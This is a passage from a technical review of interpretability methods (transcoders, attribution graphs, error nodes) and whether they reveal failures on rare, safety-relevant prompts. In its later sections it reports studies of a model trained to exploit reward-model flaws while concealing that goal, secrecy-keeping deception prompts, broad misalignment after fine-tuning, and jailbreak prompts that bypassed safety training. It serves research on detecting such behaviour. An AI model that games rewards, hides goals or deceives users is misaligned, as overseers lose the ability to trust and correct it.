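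*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) studied addition in Llama-3.1-8B without a transcoder. It found 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the layer's total, whose activity repeats as the sum increases, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Setting these neurons to zero cut accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the layer's other neurons to zero cut it only to 86%.

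The model uses the same neurons for dates. When asked which month is six months after August, it first computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant part of the model's internal state from such questions into ordinary addition prompts. The model then gave the expected sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers exactly 100 too high as correct. This is strong evidence for a periodic mechanism in Llama-3.1-8B. They warn that the finding may not hold for other models, so it doesn't show that the account of Claude 3.5 Haiku is wrong.

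Shabalin and Piotrowski then checked whether transcoders recover this mechanism. In each of three transcoders for the same layer, they found between 48 and 87 features that write to the same part of the stream and have the same periods. Most of these features closely match one of the 28 neurons. The 87 came from a transcoder with about 131,000 features. Removing all 87 cut accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%, so this transcoder had preserved much of the structure. The two descriptions also overlap, because a feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" repeats every ten numbers, so it can be both a table entry and part of a periodic code.

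Removing only the 63 features that best match neurons lowered accuracy to 75.2%, and removing only the other 24 had no noticeable effect. But removing all 87 did much more damage than removing the 63 alone, which is hard to explain if the 24 are artefacts of training, as the researchers believe. Those 24 features may instead act as backups that matter only when the main features are gone.

### A mechanism known in advance

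Researchers can also try a replacement model on a mechanism that others have already worked out. GPT-2 Small can complete "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a plausible later year. In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien traced this ability partly to MLP neurons that suppress years before the starting year and promote later ones. Goodfire, an interpretability company, examined the same task with a CLT in *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*. The CLT had an L0 of 79 and a token accuracy of 59%, consistent with the results in *Circuit Tracing*.

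The researchers made a graph for the 1711 prompt and picked out the features with the largest effect on the ten most likely answers. They then measured which years each feature promoted for every possible starting year. The results only partly matched the known neurons, whose effects change with the starting year. The feature with the most influence on the answer "18" promoted large numbers, especially those above 60, but its effect hardly changed with the starting year. It could promote 62 even for a war that began in 1790.

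Other features were very narrow. One had an effect only for starting years from 06 to 14, and another only for 11, which Goodfire compares to a special-case lookup. One influential feature promoted small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires. Another promoted even years after odd ones and was also active before the second half of pairs such as "pros and cons".

The narrow features fit the idea that CLTs favour lookup tables, but how the researchers chose them may explain part of the result. A graph for 1711 tends to include features specialised for 11. The earlier study instead combined many prompts, and Goodfire acknowledges that doing the same might give a cleaner circuit. The measurements also cover only each feature's direct effect on the output. Many narrow features could together reproduce the effect of one broad neuron, and removing them as a group would test whether they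 do.

### The network's own neurons as a rival

In their October 2026 comparison of transcoders with neurons, Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that attribution graphs built from the most active neurons for each token had a lot in common with PLT graphs of the same model. In the last third of the layers, near copies of neurons made up at least 40% of the graph's nodes for every transcoder but one. In the first third, they made up at most 33%. The choice of dictionary therefore seems to matter most in early layers, where CLTs tend to place much of the computation.

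Which method imitates the network better depends on the measure. The selected neurons at first did badly on both reconstruction error and KL divergence. After the researchers trained a linear correction for the neurons' output, the neurons had a lower KL divergence than the transcoders but still a much higher reconstruction error. The researchers conclude that some of what transcoders reconstruct does not affect the model's behaviour. But the comparison may favour the neurons, because the correction was trained partly on KL divergence, while transcoders are usually trained on reconstruction alone.

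They also compared replacement scores, the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt, on 30 prompts. With 10 to 100 active units per token, the Gemma Scope transcoders scored higher than the neurons, but the researchers' own TopK transcoders did not. As the number of neurons rises to include the whole layer, the score reaches 1.0. This follows from how an MLP works. Its output is the sum of what its neurons write, so with all of them included, the error is

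$$\epsilon = \mathrm{MLP}(x) - \sum_i a_i(x)\,d_i = 0$$

where $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ and $d_i$ the vector it writes. Without error nodes, all influence must trace back to tokens.

In Gemma 3 4B, this perfect score would require 10,240 neurons per layer, many of them active on unrelated things. The replacement score measures how much of the computation a graph covers, not how well anyone understands it, so it means little without the number of active units. A higher score also doesn't show which of two conflicting graphs is right, since a CLT might score higher than PLTs on the licence prompt whether or not the model uses the verb features.

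### How much disagreement to expect

Even two replacement models of the same design would give somewhat different explanations. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random seed. Features with a close match in the other run accounted for 30% of feature activity in transcoders with about 32,000 features, but only 14% in those with a million. Repeating the training would therefore probably change many of the nodes in the graph.

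Two graphs can have different nodes and still give the same explanation. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", the graph from a Gemma Scope transcoder contains features that track three ambiguous neurons. One neuron responds to both "red" and "transparent", another to colours in general, and the third to similar-sounding text such as "ted". A TopK transcoder at the same layer has features whose strongest activations are only on "red". One of these features is close to a weighted sum of four neurons, with a cosine similarity of 0.85, so a researcher can translate between the two graphs. Lange and colleagues found no such translation for the verb features.

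The method for assigning importance to a model's components can change an explanation too, even without a replacement model. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compares two such methods, EAP-IG and RelP, on the same language models and tasks. Of all the components that either method included in its circuit for a task, only 23% appeared in both circuits. For individual neurons, the figure was 16%. The circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks overlapped by 56%, so changing the method altered the circuit more than changing the task did.

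These results suggest a control for the licence case, which is to train several PLTs and CLTs on the same data with different seeds, then make every graph with the same attribution method and pruning. If some of the PLTs also lacked the verb features, their absence from one CLT would be weak evidence about CLTs in general. If every PLT had them and no CLT did, the architecture would be the likely cause. Researchers would still need an experiment in Gemma itself to show which account is right.

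## Do averages hide failures on safety-relevant prompts?

The prompts in the previous section, such as a software licence and some simple sums, resemble text that is common in the data used to train dictionaries. Safety researchers also need to explain rarer behaviour, such as a model agreeing to a kind of harmful request that it normally refuses. A replacement model can have a good average score and still fail on every prompt that produces such behaviour.

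Suppose a researcher makes attribution graphs for 10,000 prompts. The replacement score is 0.60 on 9,950 of them and 0.10 on the other 50. The mean is

$$\frac{9{,}950 \times 0.60 + 50 \times 0.10}{10{,}000} = 0.5975$$

This still rounds to 0.60. The mean can even rise while scores on the rare prompts fall. If a new dictionary scored 0.61 on the 9,950 prompts and 0 on the other 50, the mean would rise to about 0.607. A random sample of 260 prompts, the number used for the average scores in *Circuit Tracing*, would have about a 27% chance of containing none of the rare ones ($0.995^{260} \approx 0.27$).

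The arithmetic shows that an average could hide such failures, but whether it does depends on whether replacement models do worse on safety-relevant prompts.

### Why safety questions involve unusual inputs

There is good reason to expect averages to hide failures on safety-relevant prompts, because dictionaries are trained to lower their average error. A feature that halves the error on one token in a million lowers the average by 0.00005%. A feature that lowers the error by only 1%, but on one token in a hundred, lowers the average by 200 times as much. A dictionary with limited room will therefore tend to learn the second feature and leave out the first.

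Many safety questions concern inputs of the first kind. People who try to get around a model's safety training often write prompts unlike the ones in that training. If a model usually behaves well, a sample of ordinary text will contain few examples of harmful behaviour. Further training can also give a model new behaviour after researchers have finished its dictionary. Other safety questions, such as why a model flatters its users, concern everyday conversations, so averages over similar conversations should be more informative.

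### A single edited fact

In *Circuit-Diff*, Friedman and Song (2026) ran the closest thing to a controlled test. They changed one fact in Gemma-2-2B with MEMIT, which makes small changes to the MLP weights in chosen layers, here layers 3 to 10. After one such edit, the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They then used an existing CLT trained on the original model to make attribution graphs for both the original and edited models. The prompt and the CLT stayed the same, so any difference between the graphs came from the edit.

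They ran 20 trials, each with a different edited fact, and compared three kinds of prompt: those that asked for the edited fact, those that rephrased the question, and those that asked about neighbouring facts with the same original answer, such as the location of another landmark in Paris. On prompts about the edited fact, the replacement score fell by a median of about 0.3, while completeness fell by about 0.06. Both scores barely changed on neighbouring prompts. If one prompt in 10,000 concerned the edited fact, a fall of 0.3 would lower the average replacement score by 0.00003.

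The replacement score probably fell further than completeness because the edit affects early layers. In the small graph from the section on error terms, feature F1 got all its input from the token. If half of that input came from a new error instead, the replacement score would fall from 0.60 to 0.30, because every path from the token runs through F1. Completeness would fall only from 0.81 to 0.67, because it is an average over three nodes and F1 is just one of them. In a real graph with hundreds of nodes, the gap could be wider.

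Friedman and Song also tried to repair the CLT by fine-tuning it on the edited model's activations over Wikipedia text, but its scores on edited prompts recovered very little. This was a weak test of whether a repair is possible, because they stopped training once the CLT did as well on held-out Wikipedia text as it had before the edit. All 20 trials met that target at the first check, after 100 steps and about 181,000 tokens. The damage barely affected the average over general text, so training stopped before it could repair much. Training on text about the edited fact would be a fairer test.

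Editing more facts in the same model increased the damage. With ten edits instead of one, the replacement score on edited prompts fell from 0.47 to 0.36, then stayed near 0.35 up to 1,000 edits. Completeness fell only from 0.85 to 0.82, so someone who looked at completeness alone would have missed most of the change.

An edited fact is an imperfect stand-in for a rare prompt. The CLT was trained on the network before the edit, whereas a model already has its knowledge of an obscure subject when researchers train its dictionary. MEMIT may also leave artifacts. One feature with no clear meaning was among the most changed in 12 of 25 edits on unrelated subjects, and it appeared at the token and in the layers where MEMIT makes its changes. Friedman and Song suspect that it tracks the edit itself. Some of the fall in the scores might come from the editing method rather than the new fact. The closest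 practical parallel to the edited network is a model that developers have trained further without updating its dictionary.

### Garbled and unusual prompts

Ameisen and colleagues give an example with an unusual prompt and an unchanged network. A user asks Claude 3.5 Haiku for harmful software in heavily garbled text, and the model refuses. Features related to refusal are active at the start of the reply, but almost all the nodes on the request are error nodes, so the researchers can't trace the refusal to anything in it. The graph doesn't show whether the model refused because of the harmful purpose or because of the strange text. Knowing which would help predict whether the model would refuse a similar request in normal English.

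They don't find this failure surprising, because the prompt is so unlike typical text. They chose the prompt to illustrate a limitation, so it shows that error nodes can hide the whole explanation, but not how often they do.

Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, used SAEs to test unusual inputs more systematically. They trained a small language model on simple stories without typing errors, so that any typo would be new to it. When every word contained a typo, the SAE at layer 6 used nearly 30% more distinct features than on clean text. Typos also increased the number of active features in Llama 3.1 8B, a much larger model. Typos in 5% of the words of each question lowered that model's accuracy on a standard multiple-choice test from 66.7% to 51.0%.

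They combine two signs of an unusual input into one "energy score":

$$F(x) = \frac{\|x - Dz\|_2^2}{s} + \sum_i z_i \log\frac{1-p_i}{p_i}$$

The first term is the reconstruction error divided by $s$, the median error on the SAE's training data. The second term sums the feature activations $z_i$, with more weight on rare features. Here $p_i$ is the share of training examples on which feature $i$ is active. With natural logarithms, the weight is 4.6 for a feature active on 1% of examples and 9.2 for one active on 0.01%.

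In the small model, the mean score rose from 527.9 on clean text to 568.7 when half the words in the same text had typos. When 20% of the words had typos, the scores overlapped heavily with those for clean text. The score therefore separates groups of texts better than it identifies a single unusual prompt. It also doesn't show how much of the change comes from reconstruction error and how much from extra features.

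That distinction matters for attribution graphs because if a transcoder activates more features on a strange prompt, its error may stay small and the replacement score may stay high, even though some of those features don't have their usual meaning. *Circuit-Diff* found a related effect in a CLT, where the number of active features per token rose nearly sevenfold as more edits were made to the prompt. A TopK transcoder can't add features this way, so a strange input would have to cause larger errors or activate the wrong features.

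Suresh and colleagues also compared adversarial prompts that got past Llama's safety training with prompts that the model refused. Of the 100 features most correlated with success, an average of 10.2 were active on the successful prompts and 5.3 on the unsuccessful ones. Some difference was bound to appear because the researchers chose the features for that correlation. The successful prompts also had more active features overall, which is more informative. This suggests that safety training tends to fail on the inputs that are most unusual for the dictionary, where an average over ordinary text is least informative.

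### Whether reconstruction loses information about harmful intent

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAEs help to detect harmful requests. Using Gemma 2 9B, they compared classifiers built on SAEs with a linear probe, a simple classifier that scores each prompt by a weighted sum of the model's activations. They trained the classifiers on harmful and harmless prompts, then tested them on new datasets. Some harmful prompts in those datasets looked harmless, and some harmless ones looked harmful, in ways the training data did not include.

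The probe trained on the original activations had an AUROC above 0.999, even on the unfamiliar prompts. AUROC is the probability that a classifier scores a random harmful prompt higher than a random harmless one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The table shows how much performance fell when the same kind of probe was trained on the SAE's reconstructions of the activations.

| SAE | Training prompts | Test prompts of the same kind | Unfamiliar prompts |
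|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.00087 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

For the original SAE, the loss was about 27 times as large on unfamiliar prompts as on familiar test prompts. Anyone who tested only on familiar prompts would have concluded that the reconstruction preserved nearly everything the probe needed. If the figures are changes in AUROC, the probe run on reconstructions would still rank about 95% of pairs of unfamiliar prompts correctly, so most of the useful information would have survived.

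Smith and colleagues conclude that the SAEs discard information relevant to harmful intent, which is the most natural reading. But because a probe learns whatever separates its training prompts, the one trained on reconstructions may instead have learned a pattern that doesn't carry over to unfamiliar prompts, even though a better pattern was available. Training a new probe on reconstructions of the unfamiliar prompts, and testing it on others of the same kind, would help distinguish the two explanations.

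They also built classifiers from small numbers of SAE features. A classifier with a single feature could not fit the training data. One with about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar prompts. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data closed about half of the gap. The original SAEs were trained on ordinary documents formatted as user prompts, with no replies from the model, so even a normal conversation differed somewhat from their training data.

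In an exchange about the post, Marks objected that classifiers built from a few features don't test whether a dictionary is complete. Even a perfect dictionary might not give better classifiers, because harmful intent might depend on many features at once. The objection is convincing for that experiment but weaker against the test on reconstructions, where the probe can use everything the SAE preserved.

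Other studies also report mixed results for SAEs as classifiers. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) compared SAE features with probes on the original activations for detecting questions that have no answer. The probes did better within one dataset, but neither method was reliably better on new datasets. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* found that SAEs sometimes beat simpler methods on individual datasets, but that adding them to a set of simpler methods brought no consistent benefit.

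All of these tests used SAEs, so the size of the loss may differ for transcoders. A linear probe can detect a harmful request but doesn't explain how the model responds to one, so it can't replace an attribution graph.

### Useful results despite the errors

A dictionary that misses a great deal can still help researchers find something important. Ameisen and colleagues found understandable mechanisms in all their main case studies, even though the graphs contained error nodes. In *Circuit-Diff*, the damaged graphs still included relevant features, such as those for Rome, Roman mythology and the papacy after the Eiffel Tower edit.

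Friedman and Song then activated such features in the unedited model, without changing its weights. Over 24 edits, activating the top 5% of the features that had appeared raised the new answer's score by 9.98, compared with 5.90 for the same number of features chosen by their influence in the graph. Their method was no better than choosing by influence at suppressing the old answer.

At OpenAI, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, looked for the cause of a safety failure. They studied a model that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on inaccurate health information. They collected 35 pairs of good and bad answers to the same prompts, then estimated how much each SAE feature contributed to each answer:

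$$\delta_i = -(g \cdot d_i)\,\left((a - \bar{a}) \cdot d_i\right)$$

Here $a$ is the model's activation, $\bar{a}$ its average over many prompts, $d_i$ the feature's direction, and $g$ the gradient of the answer's loss. The result is large if the answer depends on that direction and the direction is unusually active on the prompt. The formula uses the original activation instead of the SAE's reconstruction, so reconstruction error doesn't distort the result.

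The researchers took the 100 features whose contributions differed most between bad and good answers and changed each one in the model. Many of these changes increased or reduced misaligned behaviour. The strongest feature, which they call "provocative", produced a 53% increase in misalignment in a separate model that had shown no misaligned behaviour. It was also the top feature in a second case study, in which a model wrongly endorsed users' beliefs.

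This is good evidence that the feature can cause the behaviour, and it didn't require a complete dictionary. The method is less suited to showing that nothing else causes the behaviour. It also averages contributions over many prompts, which helps to find a common cause but could hide a cause that matters on only a few of them.

Graphs can also help predict ordinary mistakes. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) made graphs for individual steps of written reasoning by Llama 3.1 8B. A classifier predicted whether each step was wrong, using measurements such as the number of active features, how densely they were connected and how certain the model was of its output.

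| Task | AUROC of graph classifier | AUROC of best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| True-or-false logic | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| School maths problems | 0.70 | 0.63 |

The improvement is clear, particularly in arithmetic, and the researchers also corrected some mistakes by changing individual transcoder features. But the signs of a mistake differed between tasks. A classifier trained on arithmetic scored only 0.57 on school maths problems, below the best method that needed no training. A detector trained on common mistakes might therefore miss rare, dangerous ones.

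When failures are rare, false alarms can also far outnumber the failures caught. When Zhao and colleagues set the arithmetic classifier to catch 95% of mistakes, it wrongly flagged 37% of correct steps. If 100 of 10,000 steps were wrong, it would catch 95 of them and flag about 3,700 correct ones.

*Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) reports a similar pattern in systems that answer questions from retrieved documents. Correct answers tended to have deeper and better-connected graphs than answers unfaithful to the documents. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) examined 57 failures on realistic tests, 23 of them with detailed graphs, and found no single structural measure that sorted them into clear types. The two results are compatible, because telling good answers from bad ones may be easier than telling one kind of failure from another.

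Developers have also begun to use these graphs to assess new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes experiments with attribution graphs and SAE features as practical tools for assessing the model's alignment. The assessment also drew on automated behavioural tests, a review of training data and tests by outside organisations. Because the assessment has several sources of evidence, graphs can be useful for finding some problems without having to find them all.

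### Failures that error nodes reveal and failures they miss

The garbled request also supports using error terms. A researcher can see at once from the graph that it doesn't explain the refusal. An average fidelity score would not have revealed this, and a replacement model without error terms might have produced a neat explanation of a different answer. In safety work, a visibly incomplete explanation is usually less dangerous than a convincing but wrong one, because researchers know to look for other evidence.

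However, many mistakes leave no sign in the error nodes:

| Failure | How it appears in the graph |
|---|---|
| The dictionary has no feature for an unusual concept | Large error nodes on the relevant tokens |
| Developers changed the network after training the dictionary | More influence from error nodes, at least in *Circuit-Diff* |
| The answer depends on why the model attended to certain words | A complete path, with no reason for the attention |
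| The model complied because something suppressed a refusal feature | No sign of the refusal feature |
| The dictionary activates misleading features on a strange prompt | More features, possibly without larger errors |
| A CLT skipped a step that the network takes | A shorter path, often with a better score |

The suppressed refusal feature matters especially for safety because it could explain why a model complies once with a type of request it usually refuses. Ameisen and colleagues faced a similar problem when they studied why models answer questions about unfamiliar people. They compared prompts about Michael Jordan with ones about the made-up name "Michael Batkin", and focused on features active on at least one prompt in each pair. Comparing a refused request with a similar accepted one might expose a missing refusal feature in the same way, but only if the researcher already suspects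 that something is missing and can find a suitable pair.

The labels people give to features are another source of error. Ameisen and colleagues say these labels are usually much too coarse to explain when a feature is active. They misread some features even when studying addition, where they could check every possible input, and they expect dozens of refusal-related features to be harder to tell apart. If a feature labelled "harmful request" actually responded to a particular style of writing, a graph could lead to the wrong conclusion even if it had no error nodes.

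### Deception and hidden goals

There is very little direct evidence about how well replacement models explain deception. The most relevant study, *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (Lim, Leow and Chia, 2026), used 100 prompts and PLTs for Qwen3-4B. Each prompt gave the model a secret string, told it to keep the string hidden, and then had a user ask for it. The researchers counted any answer that did not reveal the string as deceptive.

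The researchers traced graphs by hand and collected 112 features that could change the model's answer. Weakening the ten most common ones made the model reveal the string in every case where it had withheld it. Strengthening them made the model withhold the string in 21% of the cases where it had revealed it, but also made it reveal the string in half of the cases where it had withheld it. This suggests that such a strong intervention may have disrupted the model's answers. They used only one strength, five times each feature's original activation.

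The study shows that features related to secrecy can affect whether a model keeps a secret. It is much weaker evidence about deception in the usual sense, because a model that openly declined to share the string would also count as deceptive. The prompts explicitly asked for secrecy, so a feature for those words might explain the result, but there would be no such words to trace if a model misled its users for its own reasons. Lim and colleagues also report no fidelity or error scores, so the study can't show whether their transcoders work better or worse on these prompts than on ordinary text.

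Hidden goals have received a little more attention. In one experiment, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. The model did not reveal this goal under ordinary questioning. The researchers found a relevant feature inside it, but they already knew the goal and were unsure whether the feature would have helped investigators who didn't.

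None of these studies compares replacement scores between honest and deceptive answers, or between prompts where a hidden goal affects the answer and prompts where it doesn't. *Circuit-Diff* suggests a way to do this. Researchers could train a hidden goal into a model that already has a dictionary, then make graphs for the same prompts before and after training. If the scores fell only on prompts where the goal affects the answer, averages would be hiding safety-relevant failures. If the scores stayed high on those prompts but the goal didn't appear in the graphs, error nodes wouldn't reveal the failures either.

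## What a report on one explained prompt should contain

A researcher who studies a single prompt usually wants to support a specific claim, for example that a model refused because it recognised the request as dangerous. Each of the four views requires different evidence, and readers can weigh the claim only if they see all of it for the same prompt. There is no agreed format for reporting this evidence. The scheme proposed below is new, but it mostly combines measures that others developed.

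| What to give | What it checks | How to get it |
|---|---|---|
| Output with no error terms, next to the original output | Whether the features alone give the same answer | Run the replacement model without correction |
| Replacement and completeness scores, before and after pruning | How much of the computation the graph covers | Existing tools, plus a recalculation after pruning |
| Influence of errors by layer and token | Where the explanation breaks off | Calculate from the graph |
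| Strength and traced share of each pathway in the explanation | Whether the graph covers the steps that the claim needs | Calculate from the graph |
| Predicted and measured effects of interventions | Whether the original network behaves as the graph implies | Existing tools for the measurements, the graph for the predictions |
| Results on variants of the prompt | How far the explanation extends | Write the variants and repeat the tests |

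The error map and the pathway shares are the main additions. Both come from the influence matrix $B$ behind the graph scores. The error map lists each error node's entry in the output's row, by layer and token. The traced share of a feature $n$ is the part of its input that leads back to the prompt:

$$\tau_n = \sum_{t\,\in\,\text{tokens}} B_{nt}$$

If the explanation says that a particular word activated the feature, the report should also give the share from that word alone. A feature for danger might trace back almost entirely to the prompt, but mostly to words other than the one the explanation names.

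Current tools supply much of the data for such a report. The *circuit-tracer* library from Hanna and colleagues returns a matrix of direct effects that includes the error nodes, and it can prune the graph. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features and graphs, provides replacement and completeness scores. The pipeline in *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* produces a report for each graph with those scores, the share of features that are labeled, and a measure of stability across prompts.

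For interventions, *circuit-tracer* returns the new logits and feature activations, but researchers have to calculate the predictions themselves. They should also change its default setting from iterative to constrained patching.

A report should state the settings of each intervention so that readers can repeat it. Hanna and colleagues do this when they repeat the Dallas experiment in Gemma-2-2B. They multiplied the Texas features by −4, set the California features to ten times their original value, and limited both changes to layers 16–21. The top answer changed from "Austin", with a probability of 44%, to "Sacramento", with 30%. But without a predicted effect size, the experiment shows only that these features can change the answer, not whether the graph gives them the right weight.

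### Why one matching output is weak evidence

A small circuit can match the model on one prompt by coincidence. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found a striking example in GPT-2 small. They looked for circuits, made of the model's own components, that choose between singular and plural verbs. To test a circuit, they let its connections respond to the prompt and held all other connections at their values from a contrasting prompt. They then calculated its unfaithfulness:

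$$U = \left|1 - \frac{Q_{\text{circuit}}}{Q_{\text{model}}}\right|$$

Here $Q$ is the change in preference for the correct verb between the contrasting prompt and the real one. A perfect match scores 0. On one prompt, a circuit with 31 connections scored 0.267, but adding more connections raised the score to about 80.

For example, suppose the model computes $2x$ and the prompt corresponds to $x = 1$. A small circuit that always outputs 2 matches the model exactly on this prompt, but at $x = 3$ it outputs 2 instead of 6. A larger circuit that computes $2x + 0.5$ is off by only 0.5 for every $x$, but it looks worse on the original prompt.

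Wu and colleagues therefore propose a pessimistic score, which is the worst score of a circuit and all larger ones:

$$\bar{U}(m) = \max_{\hat{m}\,\ge\,m} U(\hat{m})$$

In practice, they give each circuit the worst score among the tested circuits of its size or larger. If circuits with 30, 100, 300 and 1,000 connections scored 0.3, 5, 0.4 and 0.1, their pessimistic scores would be 5, 5, 0.4 and 0.1, so a lucky match would no longer give the smallest circuit a good score.

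Extreme scores need careful reading, though. Wu and colleagues trace most of them to prompts on which $Q_{\text{model}}$ is close to zero, as in the grammar circuit built from SAE features. They consider the variation between prompts "largely benign". A report should therefore include both the difference and the ratio.

Researchers could adapt the pessimistic score to attribution graphs by running the replacement model at several pruning levels, without error terms and with only the features that survive pruning. For each pruning level, they would report the largest disagreement with the original model found at that level or any less severe one.

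### Testing the claimed connections

A circuit is usually a claim that certain components affect certain others. Researchers can test it leniently by keeping the chosen components' full output, or strictly by keeping only the claimed connections.

Suppose a circuit includes a path from component A to the answer through B, but A actually acts through C. A test that keeps all of A's connections would preserve the answer and seem to confirm the circuit, while one that keeps only the connection from A to B would not preserve the answer.

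*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a circuit's accuracy can depend on which connections are kept. The researchers extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a task in which the model must copy a word from earlier in a sequence. They used words from four frequency bands, plus a mixed set as a control, and then tested the connections that appeared under all five conditions. Depending on the model, accuracy was between 0.12 and 0.62 when they kept only these shared connections, and between 0.51 and 0.99 when they kept every outgoing connection of the components involved. The gap between the two grew from 0.22 in the smallest model to 0.85 in the largest.

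These circuits consist of attention heads and MLPs, so the gap may be a different size for transcoder features, but the same problem arises. Switching off a feature in the original network changes everything the feature affects, including through routes missing from the explanation. For each important connection, a report should therefore include a blocking test, which involves changing the first feature while holding the second fixed.

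A circuit that passes this test may not be unique. In the largest model, only 21–27% of connections appeared in all three circuits that Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted for the same frequency band. These circuits still performed almost equally well on each other's test data. A report can therefore say that a set of connections is sufficient for a behaviour without claiming that it is the only such set.

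### Testing the explanation on variants

An explanation of one prompt often suggests a more general rule, for example that the model refuses whenever it recognises a dangerous mixture. Variants of the prompt can test that rule. *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) varies the wording, complexity or subject matter of four standard tasks without changing what the model has to do. It tests whether a circuit found on one variant works on another, and counts a failure only if the drop is larger than sampling noise could explain.

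Of 136 pairs of variants, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in one direction and 7 in neither. In one task, the model was given a list of objects in boxes and had to say what a particular box contained. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first object scored 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

A circuit can even have the opposite effect on another prompt. Wu and colleagues tested a circuit for the prompt "The senators like to watch television shows and" on the prompt "The teachers the parent". Both prompts should lead to a plural verb. On the second prompt, the full model gave plural verbs 0.12 more probability than singular verbs, and the prompt's own circuit gave them 0.07 more, but the circuit from the first prompt gave them 0.22 less.

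These results seem to conflict with those of Bayat Makou and colleagues, whose circuits looked different but worked on each other's inputs. This is probably because Bayat Makou and colleagues changed only how common the words were, while the other two studies changed the structure or content of the prompt. The studies suggest that researchers should test transfer directly, because overlap between circuits predicts it poorly. In Rai and colleagues' study, the median overlap was almost the same for pairs that transferred in both directions (0.54) as for those that transferred in only one (0.55).

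An explanation that fails on a variant may still be correct for the original prompt, but researchers cannot apply it as widely. The most useful set of variants includes some for which the explanation predicts a different answer, because a replacement model that always gives the same answer would pass all the others.

### Reporting on many prompts

Researchers who explain a collection of prompts should publish the distribution of each measure, not only its mean. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit et al., 2026), which presents a library for training CLTs, reports overall scores of about 0.8 for replacement and 0.95 for completeness, along with one example graph that has a replacement score of 0.77. Readers can't tell from this whether a score of 0.3 would be rare or common, but they could if they also had the median and the 5th percentile. Estimating low percentiles requires a large sample, however,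 because the lowest 5% of 20 prompts is a single prompt, compared with 15 prompts in a sample of 300.

Researchers should also report results separately for each type of prompt, because a good overall score can hide two different mechanisms. Rai and colleagues showed this by mixing arithmetic with the task about objects in boxes. In Llama 3.1 8B, the circuit for arithmetic scored −0.17 on boxes, and the circuit for boxes scored 0.12 on arithmetic. A single circuit extracted from the mixture scored 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on boxes, so its scores alone did not reveal that it combined two mechanisms.

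For rare failures, the number of prompts sets a limit on what a clean result can show. If a fraction $p$ of prompts fail, the probability of seeing no failures in $n$ random prompts is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If researchers test 300 prompts and find no failures, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. To get below 0.1%, they would need 3,000 prompts with no failures. If they find one failure in $n$ prompts, the limit rises to about $4.7/n$, or 1.6% for 300 prompts.

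This rule applies only to prompts drawn independently and in the same way as the sample. A sample of 300 ordinary conversations puts no limit on the failure rate for prompts written to get around safety training. Three hundred versions of one template with different names are much weaker evidence than 300 unrelated prompts. People who attack a model choose their prompts deliberately, so even a random sample of past attacks may not represent future ones. Researchers also need to define a failure before they look at the results.

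### An invented report

In this invented example, a user asks a model, "Can I mix bleach and ammonia to clean a bath?", and the model answers "No". The researchers claim that features for the chemicals' names activate features for danger, which promote "No". Another route to the answer runs through features for yes-or-no questions.

On 300 random conversations, the uncorrected replacement model always chose the same first word as the original. The graph for this prompt has the following connections:

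| Node | Where its input comes from |
|---|---|
| "No" | 0.70 question features, 0.20 danger features, 0.10 errors |
| Question features | 0.96 tokens, 0.04 errors |
| Danger features | 0.25 chemical-name features, 0.75 errors |
| Chemical-name features | 0.80 tokens, 0.20 errors |

The scores are good:

$$S_{\text{rep}} = 0.70 \times 0.96 + 0.20 \times 0.25 \times 0.80 \approx 0.71$$

$$S_{\text{comp}} = \frac{1 \times 0.90 + 0.70 \times 0.96 + 0.20 \times 0.25 + 0.05 \times 0.80}{1 + 0.70 + 0.20 + 0.05} \approx 0.85$$

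Both are higher than the published scores for the 18-layer CLT's example graph. The rest of the report is less reassuring:

| Measure | Before pruning | After pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement score | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Completeness score | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Traced share of question features | 96% | 96% |
| Traced share of danger features | 20% | 0% |

Pruning removes the chemical-name features because they carry only 0.05 of the influence on the output. The overall scores hardly change, but the pruned graph no longer traces any of the danger features' input to the prompt. In the error map, errors have a total influence of 0.29, and about half of that (0.15) enters at the word "ammonia" in layers 5–8, where the explanation needs the most support.

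The outputs are also close. The original model gives "No" a probability of 92%, and the uncorrected replacement model gives it 84%. But when the researchers ask about vinegar and water instead, the original model answers "Yes" and the replacement model still answers "No". The replacement model may simply answer "No" to questions of this form.

Finally, the researchers remove groups of features from the original network and measure the change in the logit for "No". They also compute the cosine between the predicted and measured changes in later features.

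| Features removed | Predicted change | Measured change | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | −3.5 | −3.1 | 0.92 |
| Danger | −1.0 | −2.4 | 0.81 |
| Chemical names | −0.25 | −1.1 | 0.35 |
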